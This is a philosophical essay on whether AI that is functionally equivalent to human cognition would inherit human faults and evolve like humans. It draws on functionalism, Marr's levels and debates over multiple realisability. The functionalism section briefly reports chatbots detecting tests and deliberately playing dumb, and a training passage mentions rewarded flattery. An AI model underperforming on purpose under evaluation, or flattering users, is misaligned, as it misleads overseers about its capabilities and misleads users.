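# Does functional equivalence to human cognition give AI human faults and human-like evolution?

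## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Two systems are functionally equivalent when they do the same job, whatever they are made of. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, though they share almost no parts. Philosophers have applied this idea to minds since the middle of the twentieth century. Now that computer programs can converse, write and solve problems, people ask whether a program that does what human thinking does must resemble a human thinker in other ways too. Such a program might misremember, misjudge odds and believe what suits it, as people do. It might also evolve along a path similar to the one that produced the human mind.

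In numbered steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. What makes something a mental state of a given kind is what it does.
2. A certain artificial intelligence (AI) system does what human cognition does.
3. So that system has the same cognitive states as a human being.
4. Human faults come with those states.
5. So the system has human faults.
6. Human minds arose by evolution and still change by it.
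7. So a system equivalent to a human mind could evolve as humans do.

The argument splits in two after step 3. Step 5 needs a reason to think that faults accompany cognitive states, and step 7 needs a reason to think that a way of evolving does too. Neither conclusion supports the other, so a reader can accept one and reject the other without contradiction.

The list is a reconstruction. People assert pieces of it, mostly in interviews and commentary, without saying how the pieces connect. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, comes close to step 3. In a June 2026 interview reported in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he spoke of non-biological things "that are other beings like us". He has also defended something like step 5, comparing language models' occasional invention of facts to confabulation, the human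 habit of filling gaps in memory with plausible inventions. Confabulations, he said, "are exactly what people do, we do it all the time". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes that remark in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* and rejects it. He replies that people make mistakes but rarely make things up wholesale, outside disorders such as schizophrenia, whereas ChatGPT had claimed with full confidence that Marcus owned a pet chicken named Henrietta.

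Other sources rely only on AI's behaviour to argue that it has human faults. Melbourne Business School's *Five ways GenAI is like a deeply flawed human* describes asking ChatGPT for a poem in the style of a Colombian poet who never existed. The model supplied elaborate poems and an explanation of her style. The article attributes this to "garbage in, garbage out", meaning faulty input to the model, and doesn't use steps 1 to 3. A 2024 post from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern computer systems, starts from the opposite premise, that AI and the human mind are not equivalent, and concludes that nobody can predict one by comparing it with the other. That doesn't follow either. A human navigator and an autopilot work differently, but if both rely on the same wrong chart, they will hit the same rock.

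None of these statements mentions evolution. Step 6 on its own is fairly uncontroversial. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019), for instance, calls humans "the first general intelligence on this planet" and refers to capabilities that have evolved far enough for people to debate building a synthetic one. The move from step 6 to step 7 is the most heavily reconstructed part of the list. It is what someone would have to believe to get from "it works like a human mind" to "it could evolve like one".

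### Functionalism

Step 1 is functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains that, for a functionalist, mental states are like mousetraps rather than diamonds. A mousetrap can be a sprung bar on a wooden platform, a box or a patch of glue, as long as it can catch or kill mice. A diamond has to be carbon in a particular crystal lattice, so cubic zirconia would not be diamond even if it matched diamond's hardness and clarity.

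Pain is the usual worked example. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends in turn to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. The philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to write such a definition without using any mental words. Replace each mental term with a variable and assert that something fills the gap:

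∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

Here x stands in for pain, y for the belief, z for the desire and w for the anxiety. Any creature with internal states that fit the pattern has all four. The formula has no terms for neurons or silicon, so it allows for multiple realisability, the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam made this claim the best-known argument for functionalism.

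The relations among inner states matter as much as outward behaviour. Behaviourism, an older school, tried to explain mental states using only behaviour and tendencies to behave, and it had trouble explaining people who believe it will rain but leave the umbrella at home because they enjoy getting wet. A functionalist can say that the belief leads to taking an umbrella only in combination with a wish to stay dry. So under step 1, similar behaviour is not enough to establish similar minds, and step 2 must also show that the inner states are related in similar ways.

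Step 4 also depends on where functionalists get the generalisations that go into the formula. Some take them from common sense, which roughly outlines what a belief does but includes little about the particular mistakes believers make. Others take them from experimental psychology, whose theories might well include those mistakes, such as a measured tendency to ignore background frequencies when judging a probability. The second version makes step 4 easier to support, because human faults become part of the definition of human states. But a machine without the human pattern of mistakes would then, strictly, lack those states, which makes step 2 harder to support, because anyone asserting it would need to have checked for the mistakes already.

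Most of the long dispute over whether functionalism can explain consciousness doesn't matter for this argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers accept functionalism for beliefs and other states that are about something, but deny that it can account for sensations. The faults in step 5 belong to the first group. They are faults of cognition and conduct, and a system could neglect a background frequency or invent a reference whether or not it feels anything. Chatbots sometimes detect that they are being tested and then play dumb, which Hinton, in the Big Technology interview, takes as a sign that they are conscious. His critics answer that a model needs no inner experience to recognise a test. Both sides can agree that the behaviour occurs, which is what matters for questions about error and motive.

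### Marr's three levels

"Does what human cognition does", in step 2, can mean several things, which David Marr's three levels of explanation help to separate. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr argued that to fully understand any device that processes information, we must explain what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical material it runs on.

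His example is a supermarket cash register. At the top level the register adds, rather than, say, multiplies, because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Changing the order of the goods or paying for them in two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. At the middle level the register represents numbers in some notation and follows a procedure, typically adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. At the bottom level there are wires and transistors, or gears in an older machine. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same procedure as the register, but in different physical material.

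The levels constrain each other only loosely, so systems that do the same task can have different faults. The child may forget to carry and make 37 plus 25 come to 52. The register won't make that mistake, but if it has room for only six digits, it may answer 999,999 plus 1 with a row of zeros, which no child would. Both do the addition a shopper needs, but they go wrong in different places for different reasons. Marr wrote, "Different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information, and he used this as a research tool. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised a procedure for matching the images from two eyes, but evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. A second procedure of theirs for the same task fitted the evidence better.

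So two systems can match at the top level and have different faults. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports, called systems weakly equivalent if they agree in inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also agree in the process between. Step 4 looks much more plausible for strongly equivalent systems. Even a match at the top level takes more than matching outputs, because that level also covers why the device computes what it does. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that explaining why requires looking outside the device, at the surroundings in which it has to work.

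### How a language model is made

In most current discussion, the "certain AI system" of step 2 is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters, which are roughly like the strengths of connections between nerve cells. These values start out random. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton recalls that most AI researchers once thought it was nonsense to expect such a network to learn anything complicated. He says the basic problem was how to decide whether to strengthen or weaken each connection.

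For language models, the answer begins with predicting text. Developers feed the network passages from a huge collection of writing, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. A standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the fragment that actually came next:

error = −ln p

The error is about 2.3 if the network gave the right continuation a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gave a probability of 0.9. Gradient descent then changes each parameter in the direction that most reduces the error, and this process repeats an enormous number of times. To predict well across encyclopedias, novels, arguments and computer code, the network has to learn a lot about how people write and something about the subjects they write about.

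After this stage, a network continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as requests paired with good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates the preferences of human raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

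This process doesn't require the network to reach its answers the way a human would. It may do so in places where that is a good way to predict what people write, but nobody designs it to, and it is hard to check afterwards. Robert Wright, in an excerpt from his book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026), argues that these networks' behaviour is hard to predict partly because it is hard to see what goes on inside them. Chatham House points out that human cognition isn't well understood either. Marcus, in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, objects to Hinton that similar outputs do not show that two entities arrived at them by similar means. This is logically correct, but it leaves open how similar the means are, and his own description of models as memorising, in effect, the whole internet is also a claim about mechanism that needs evidence.

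The training process does give another reason to accept step 5. People wrote most of the training text, which contains their misconceptions, and human raters may reward a confident or flattering answer over a correct one. A model could therefore learn human errors even if its cognitive states were nothing like a person's. So a human error in a model is weak evidence for step 3, because imitation would produce it too.

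### Natural selection

The part of the argument about evolution rests on natural selection, which changes a population only when its members vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates because of those traits.

Take a population of beetles, half of them brown and half green, whose young always have the parent's colour. To keep the sums easy, let each beetle reproduce alone and then die. Birds spot the green ones more easily, so a brown beetle leaves three surviving offspring on average and a green one leaves two. If p is the brown share in one generation, the share in the next is

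p′ = 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p))

which takes the brown beetles from 50 per cent to 60 and then to about 69. Now remove the conditions one at a time. If every beetle is brown, there is nothing to select. If colour depends on the soil where the egg hatches and owes nothing to the parent, the survivors' advantage vanishes with each new brood. If the birds are colour-blind and eat both kinds alike, the shares may drift by chance but nothing pushes them in a particular direction.

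In the beetle example, the population evolves, and no single beetle does. Functional equivalence is a relation between two systems, and a system can have it without belonging to a population. An exact electronic counterpart of one person's mind, running on a single computer and never copied, would presumably share that person's biases, but it would not evolve. Bacteria, by contrast, evolve readily but have no beliefs that could be wrong. Step 7 therefore depends on facts about how AI systems vary, get copied and go out of use, which step 3 does not provide.

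Step 6 doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns where human minds came from, and the functional definition of pain refers only to what the state does now. Similarly, a mousetrap that came together by accident would catch mice just as well as an identical one built by a carpenter. Some philosophers do include history in the definition of a function, so that a heart's function is to pump blood because selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. Under that definition, the argument has a problem earlier, at step 3, because a language model does not share the ancestry that gave human states their functions.

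## Multiple realisability and its limits

Anyone who thinks that mental states are brain states can reject the argument about AI before reaching step 2, because a computer has no brain. The usual answer is multiple realisability, which, if true, means that a machine does not need neurons to have mental states. Philosophers have argued about this claim for more than fifty years, and some of their objections weaken step 4, the claim that human faults come with human states, more than they weaken the idea that a machine could have a mind.

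### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam made the case for multiple realisability in a 1967 paper that he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argued against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical-chemical brain state, as temperature is identical to mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam treated this theory as a scientific hypothesis, though some philosophers called it unintelligible, and asked what would have to be the case if it were true. If pain is a certain brain state, then the brains of mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrial animals that feel pain must all be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it.

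That is a demanding requirement, and the theory must meet it for every other psychological state too, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam's candidate was hunger, which an octopus and a mammal can both feel. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some shared state of this sort has a different physical basis in each. A brain-state theorist could define hunger as being in either the octopus's physical state or the mammal's, but Putnam thought this too contrived to take seriously.

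The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

Different physical kinds can realise the same mental kind, at least in some cases. When they can, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises, mostly (a). The octopus is a real example that supports (a). Other standard examples are imaginary, such as silicon androids and Martians with green slime inside. They still count because brain-state theorists held that mental states are identical to brain states by natural law, and such a law must hold in every physically possible case.

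Putnam's own proposal was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, and he borrowed the theory of computation to say what that means. Describe the organism by a table that gives, for each state it can be in and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of every possible next state:

P(next state is j | present state is i, input is s)

The table gives probabilities for movements and other outputs in the same way. Suppose that when a system in state 1 smells food, it has a 0.9 probability of starting to eat and moving into state 2. Once its stomach is full, it almost always moves into state 3, in which it ignores food. State 1 looks a lot like hunger, and nothing in the table depends on what the system is made of.

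Putnam conceded that everything fits some table, so the theory has to specify the right kind. For pain, he wanted the table to include something like preferences, something like learning from experience, and sensors that signal damage to the body. He left psychologists to fill in the rest. They have never produced a complete table for a human, so nobody can settle step 2 by comparing a language model's table with a person's.

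### Fodor and the case for functionalism

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument beyond pain to whole sciences. He distinguished token physicalism, which holds that every particular event is a physical event, from type physicalism, which holds, roughly, that every property in the laws of any science is a physical property. He granted token physicalism for the sake of argument but thought type physicalism very unlikely.

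His example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good: people spend the debased coin and hoard the sound one. Write a law of economics as S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of one kind bring about situations of another. To reduce it to physics, you would need physical kinds P₁ and P₂ such that:

S₁ ↔ P₁
S₂ ↔ P₂
P₁ → P₂

One monetary exchange involves strings of wampum (shell beads), another dollar bills, and another a signature on a cheque. Each is a physical event, but the only physical description that covers them all is a long list of alternatives, and no law of physics is about such a mixed group. Fodor expected the same to be true in psychology, and thought it increasingly likely that some automata could fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones.

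Money also illustrates the trouble with step 4. Beads, bills and cheques can all settle a debt, but only the cheque can bounce.

Two years earlier, Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, had used multiple realisability to support functionalism. They gave three empirical grounds for multiple realisability. Different brain structures can do the same job, as when a right-handed person develops language in the right hemisphere after an early injury. Distantly related animals may have evolved similar psychologies by different physiological routes. And if psychological terms can apply to artefacts at all, engineers could probably build a machine that resembles an organism psychologically but not physiologically. The right definition of a mental state must therefore be more abstract than any physical description, as functional definitions are.

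The point about artefacts is conditional, and its condition is what someone who doubts machine minds wants settled, so it can't be evidence that any machine has psychological states. Block and Fodor also criticised the version of functionalism built on Putnam's tables, and called their objections, taken together, "fairly decisive". One objection was that such a table can't plausibly distinguish a standing state, such as a belief, from a passing one, such as a sensation. Putnam later turned against functionalism because he thought two systems can share a mental state without sharing a computational state. If he was right, a model that believed what a person believes might still be computing something quite different, and we would have even less reason to expect it to make the same mistakes.

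### Possible realisers and actual ones

Multiple realisability is the claim that something other than the human brain could realise a given mental state, while multiple realisation is the claim that something else actually does. According to *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* (2020), a difference in materials is not enough for either claim. The realisers must belong to distinct kinds under some independent scheme of classification, so pointing out differences between two examples is not enough to show that they are distinct realisers.

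The brain-state theory is false if a non-human system could realise human mental states, so many philosophers have been content with imagined cases such as androids and Martians. Step 3 of the argument about AI requires that the particular system in question does realise those states, not just that it could or that some other non-human system does.

### Is it really the same state?

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some earlier critics accepted that mental states are multiply realisable but denied that this prevents them from being reduced to physical states; more recent critics have questioned whether multiple realisation is as widespread as philosophers assumed.

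Jaegwon Kim belongs mostly to the earlier group. He agreed that no single physical state need underlie pain in every creature, but proposed a separate reduction for each type of structure. Pain would be one physical state in creatures with human-like nervous systems and another in creatures built like an octopus. Physics already treats temperature this way. It is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something slightly different in a solid, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the types of structure become too narrow. Learning and injury change which tissue does which job, so a reduction may end up covering only one person at one time, and psychology would lose its general laws.

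Kim's second, more radical argument was that scientific kinds are grouped by their causal powers, and each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. States with different realisers therefore have different powers and belong to different kinds, even if everyone calls them all "pain". Colin Klein has pointed to brittleness as a similar case, since few if any discoveries about brittle steel hold for brittle glass. But Klein also rejects Kim's assumption that only kinds tied to one sort of realiser can explain anything, because idealised models explain things too. If Kim and Klein are even partly right about kinds, a finding about human memory might hold for a neural network, but it would have to be tested there, just as a finding about brittle steel would have to be tested on glass.

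William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realisation looks common only because philosophers compare minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count a person and an octopus as being in the same state, pain, but treat small anatomical differences between their brains as differences in kind. Bechtel and Mundale argued that if pains and brains are described in equal detail, either both match or both differ. They added that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying other species, and took this as a sign that the species share mechanisms.

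Ken Aizawa replied that multiple realisation would not prevent anyone from comparing brains across species. Carrie Figdor pointed to brain scans in which the same task activates different regions in different people, or in the same person on different occasions. McGrath and Russin's *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a reply that applies better to machines. To find the "same brain area" in an artificial network, you would have to define the area entirely by what it does. The brain-state theorist could still say that minds are identical to brain states, but "brain state" would then mean the kind of abstract functional state that Putnam was defending.

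That reply is convincing as a defence of multiple realisation, but Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about grain still applies to the argument about AI. It's easy to show that a language model and a person are alike at a coarse grain, since both answer questions and use what came earlier in a conversation. But that doesn't settle the much finer question of whether both ignore background frequencies when judging a probability.

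Lawrence Shapiro poses a dilemma for multiple realisability. Two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, aren't two realisations of anything interesting, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. If two devices do differ in ways that matter to the job, Shapiro thinks they belong to different kinds, and that any laws they still share will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that mousetraps can catch mice. Either way, no single interesting kind has several realisations.

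Carl Gillett answered that Shapiro had assumed the wrong picture of realisation. Shapiro's argument works if a property and its realiser belong to the same object, as a corkscrew's function and its rigidity do. In most scientific explanations, Gillett said, the property belongs to a whole and the realising properties belong to its parts. The parts can then differ a great deal while the whole has exactly the same property. Aizawa has collected cases in which one difference among the parts makes up for another. Electrical resistance makes a simple illustration. A wire's resistance depends on its resistivity ρ, length L and cross-section A:

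R = ρL / A

Aluminium has about 1.6 times the resistivity of copper, so an aluminium wire of the same length with about 1.6 times the cross-section has the same resistance. This looks like an exact match with different realisers, which Shapiro said we wouldn't find. But aluminium melts at about 660°C and copper at about 1,085°C, so a hot enough fire can make the aluminium circuit fail while the copper one keeps working. The example is therefore a good answer to Shapiro, but it doesn't support step 4.

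In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) and an earlier paper, Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned these worries into a test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two systems are a genuine case of multiple realisation only if they meet these conditions:

- The science that studies the function, such as psychology, puts them in the same kind.
- The science that studies the realisers, such as neuroscience, puts them in different kinds.
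- The differences between the realisers are part of how each system manages to perform the shared function.
- Those differences go beyond ordinary individual variation in how well or how exactly systems of that kind perform it.

The single-lens camera eye and the many-faceted compound eye of insects pass the test in Polger and Shapiro's 2016 book, but many famous cases fail it. Researchers once rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but they were worse than ordinary ferrets at telling visual patterns apart. Polger and Shapiro conclude that the function isn't the same, so the ferrets aren't a case of multiple realisation. Mazviita Chirimuuta replies that such strict conditions would exclude much of what biologists find interesting about living systems, which keep working when their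 parts change. Ronald Endicott complains that Polger and Shapiro want to revive the brain-state theory but offer few if any examples of a mental state identical to a brain state.

Readers who side with Chirimuuta can say that both groups of ferrets have vision, realised differently, and so share a function but make different errors. Those who agree with Polger and Shapiro will say that the difference in errors is itself a reason to deny that the function is shared. On either view, no one can predict the errors from a shared function. Polger and Shapiro also say that two systems that behave alike in the same circumstances may still not share a psychological function. A chatbot's fluent conversation would therefore not satisfy even the first of their conditions.

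### What neurons do besides fire

The philosopher Rosa Cao makes a different argument against the thesis in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She accepts that function is what matters but argues that the brain's functions are so rich that very few things could perform them all. Zenon Pylyshyn had imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and he expected the person to go on speaking as before. This sounds feasible if a neuron is a switch that either fires or doesn't.

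But neurons do much more than that. They respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue without needing a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and adenosine, one of its breakdown products, also carry signals between cells. A neuron's branches can fire locally and release chemical signals with little or no effect on the cell body, so a whole neuron may not be the right unit to replace. A chip would also have to match each cell's internal changes, because those alter how the cell responds next time.

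Each extra job a material must do rules out some candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that one material in ten can do any given job and that the jobs are independent. Then one in 10ᵏ can do k jobs, or one in a million for six. Software could in principle replace the chemistry, but Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. Speed is also part of the function, because a mind has to respond in time to events around it.

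How much this proves depends on which of the brain's jobs count as part of thinking. A critic of Cao could compare the brain's chemistry to the fan in a computer, which has to run but plays no part in the calculation. Cao answers that evolution left the brain's energy supply and its information processing too entangled to separate. Adenosine, for example, builds up while a person is awake and makes them sleepy, and caffeine works largely by blocking its receptors. Sleepy people misread signs and forget what they came for. A brain of chips that copied every pattern of firing in a rested person, but left out adenosine, would presumably never get tired in that way. Either drowsiness is part of the function, and the chips don't duplicate it, or it isn't, and the chips have the function without the fault.

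The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between the program and the machine that runs it, because its cells must constantly maintain themselves and because much of its work is to predict and regulate the state of a living body. He concludes that consciousness may depend on being alive, though he allows that a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. His reasoning matters here mainly for what it suggests about motives. Putnam treats hunger as a state whose function is to get an animal to eat before it starves. A language model has no metabolism to maintain, so it is hard to see what in it would serve that function, even if it writes convincingly about being hungry.

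### Deep networks as candidates

McGrath and Russin are more hopeful about machines. They call deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind current AI, the most plausible man-made realisers of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. Part of their evidence is that researchers have reconstructed parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammatical structure, from the internal states of language models, and those states seem to help cause the models' grammatical behaviour. Other networks have predicted activity in human brains well. This is better evidence than fluent output alone because it concerns how the system works. But it covers only particular capacities, and they leave it to future work to show conclusively that a specific network realises a human capacity.

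They disagree with Cao less than they seem to. Her doubts are about the whole collection of states that make up a human mind in everyday life. For very specific capacities under restrictive conditions, she says she is "agnostic, or even optimistic", and she cites neural networks for vision, hearing and language as relatively successful examples. On both views, a network could process grammar in something like the human way, but neither view gives much reason to think it would also inherit human impatience.

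McGrath and Russin mainly aim to distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has ontological autonomy if mental kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. It has methodological autonomy if researchers can and must study the mind without looking at what implements it. Multiple realisability supports ontological autonomy, at least with some plausible extra premises. McGrath and Russin argue that it doesn't support methodological autonomy, though many philosophers have thought it does.

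They use chess to explain why. People can play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape or material. Someone who knows the rules can study strategy without caring what the pawns are made of. But someone who has to work out the rules by watching would be foolish to ignore that all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, because that is a good clue that they move alike. Cognitive scientists are in the second person's position, since nobody gave them the rules of the mind.

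The same holds for anyone trying to establish step 2 for a language model. The details of how the network produces its answers are some of the best available evidence of which function it is performing, and Putnam's thesis that minds are multiply realisable doesn't justify ignoring them.

### Two eyes and one blind spot

Humans and octopuses separately evolved camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Putnam mentioned these eyes as a point in favour of the theory he was attacking, because if evolution could arrive twice at what he called "virtually identical structures", it might also arrive repeatedly at the same physical basis for pain. But the eyes differ in structure, since their retinas are wired in opposite ways.

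In a vertebrate eye, the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina, and the nerve fibres that carry their signals run across the front, on the side facing the lens. To reach the brain, the fibres gather at one point and pass through the retina as the optic nerve. That leaves no room there for light-sensitive cells, so the eye can't detect light that lands on that point. In humans, this blind spot lies about 15 degrees to the side of where the person is looking, and ten full moons in a row would fit inside it. People rarely notice it, because the other eye covers the gap and the brain fills it in to match its surroundings. In an octopus, the light-sensitive cells face the lens and their fibres leave from behind, so the fibres don't have to pass through the retina and there is no blind spot.

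If the norm is that an eye should register light from every part of its field of view, the vertebrate eye has a fault, its blind spot, that the octopus eye lacks. The fault comes from how the vertebrate eye is wired, so nobody could have predicted it from the fact that both animals see.

Mark Couch has argued that primate and octopus eyes don't share a function, because their different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing make them respond to different stimuli. But if we define human vision finely enough to include everything a human eye does and fails to do, then anything with human vision has a blind spot by definition, and we would have to look for the blind spot before we could say that a creature had human vision. Polger and Shapiro's test doesn't support the inference from shared function to shared faults either. The two eyes probably fail this test for separate realisations, since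 both form an image in much the same way and the difference in wiring contributes nothing to that. So two organs can be too similar to count as separate realisations and still not have the same faults.

Some limits do come with the job. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so any camera eye blurs detail finer than a certain angle:

θ ≈ 1.22 λ / D

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the width of the pupil and θ is in radians. For green light and a pupil three millimetres wide, the limit is a little over a hundredth of a degree. No wiring of the retina would remove it, and an octopus with the same pupil would have much the same limit.

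Multiple realisability therefore removes one objection to step 3, that nothing made of silicon could have a belief. It doesn't establish whether a particular language model has any beliefs. If a model does have them, someone still has to find out, for each human error, whether it is more like the blind spot or the blur.

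## Three grades of functional equivalence

Whether two systems make the same mistakes depends largely on how closely they match, and "functionally equivalent" can mean several degrees of match. In his 1968 book *Psychological Explanation*, Fodor distinguished weak equivalence (the same outputs for the same inputs) from strong equivalence (the same procedure too). Pylyshyn's version of strong equivalence also requires the same basic operations, and he worked out how psychologists could test for it. The philosopher David Chalmers needed a further kind for a theory of consciousness, organisational equivalence, in which systems match part for part in their causal organisation, down to a stated level of detail.

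### Two programs that multiply

Suppose two programs multiply a single digit by a longer whole number. One of them just keeps adding the longer number. For 7 × 48, it starts from 0 and adds 48 seven times:

48, 96, 144, 192, 240, 288, 336

The other uses the column method that children learn at school, and looks up the products of single digits in a stored table:

7 × 8 = 56, so write 6 and carry 5
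7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 5 = 33, so write 33 in front of the 6
Answer: 336

The programs give the same answer to every problem of this kind, so they are weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence also requires them to match at Marr's middle level, the procedure. According to Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, each intermediate state S of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and if one procedure goes from S₁ to S₂, the other must go from f(S₁) to f(S₂). The adding program passes through six running totals on its way to 336, and the column program has nothing that corresponds to them.

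This difference affects which problems take longest. Counting each addition and each look-up as one step gives:

| Problem | Steps by repeated addition | Steps by the column method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 48 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 × 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 × 4,826 | 2 | 6 |

If all steps take about the same time, 2 × 4,826 is the quickest of these problems for the adding program and the slowest for the column program.

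If both programs use the same faulty adder, whose totals always come out 1 too low, they make different mistakes even though they do the same job. On 7 × 48, the adding program uses the adder seven times and answers 329. The column program uses it once, to add the carried 5, and answers 326. On 7 × 41 there is nothing to carry, so the column program gets the right answer, 287, while the adding program answers 280.

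The basic operations matter as well as the order of the steps. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argues that a step is basic only if it involves no further mental steps. Two children might both write 6 and carry 5, one because she remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 and the other because he counts up in sevens under his breath. Their written work looks identical, but he has seven extra chances to make a mistake, and a model that treated "find 7 × 8" as a single operation would miss them.

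### Matching part for part

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states that each can be in, and the way each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the components:

next state of component i = Fᵢ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, input)

Rules also specify how the system's outputs depend on its components' states. Two systems share an organisation if their components and states pair up so that the same rules hold for both, whatever the components are made of.

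This differs from having the same procedure. Two machines could both multiply by the column method, one with separate circuits for looking up products and for adding, and the other with a single processor that does both. If the first machine's adding circuit breaks, it can still compute 7 × 41, which requires no addition, but if the second machine's processor breaks, it can't compute anything.

The level of detail has to be stated because every system has an organisation at many levels. Chalmers says that at a very coarse level a brain is two interacting hemispheres, and plenty of things consist of two interacting halves. He therefore uses a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons. Under his principle of organisational invariance, a system has exactly the same kind of experiences as a conscious system if the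 two share the same organisation at a fine enough level and are in corresponding states.

Chalmers has a shorter argument for beliefs and other cognitive states, which doesn't depend on consciousness. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2011), he points out that if causal roles make these states what they are, then systems with the same causal organisation must share them. Most properties don't carry over like this. Flying doesn't, for example, because an aeroplane can keep its causal organisation while on the ground. He makes an exception for knowledge, because whether someone knows a thing depends partly on whether it is true.

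An organisational match at the level of neurons would take the argument about AI most of the way to step 5. A machine with all of a person's dispositions would misjudge odds whenever that person would. But as Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is a conditional about what would follow if a machine had the organisation of a brain. It could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and their neighbouring cells to have that organisation. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) denies that programming a computer would be enough, because he thinks computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it.

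Marcin Miłkowski's objection in *Beyond Formal Structure* (2011) is about breakdowns. He imagines a simple machine of steel and rubber that reads a T or an F from a paper tape and replaces it with the other letter, but whose reading head is so worn that it tears the paper. Chalmers's kind of description lists the machine's states and the rules for moving between them but leaves out wear, so nobody could use it to predict the tear. Chalmers could reply that a machine with a torn tape no longer has the organisation in question. That is fair, but it means two organisationally equivalent systems can still break in different ways.

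### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, Fodor's co-author on the 1972 paper, published a thought experiment in 1981 that tests whether weak equivalence is enough for intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner for an hour. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block supposes that programmers have listed every conversation in which the partner replies sensibly. A machine acting as the partner finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next reply from it.

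Such a machine could pass for a person for the whole hour. Block concluded that it would still not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He ruled out some kinds of inner processing but didn't claim that only one kind would suffice.

The table also shows that a machine can match human outputs without sharing the causes of human error. If the programmers copied their replies from real people, the machine would show human biases, but each biased reply would be a separate entry. A person who thinks that Toronto is the capital of Canada will make mistakes in conversations about embassies, elections and pub quizzes, whereas a misprint in the table affects only the conversations that reach that entry.

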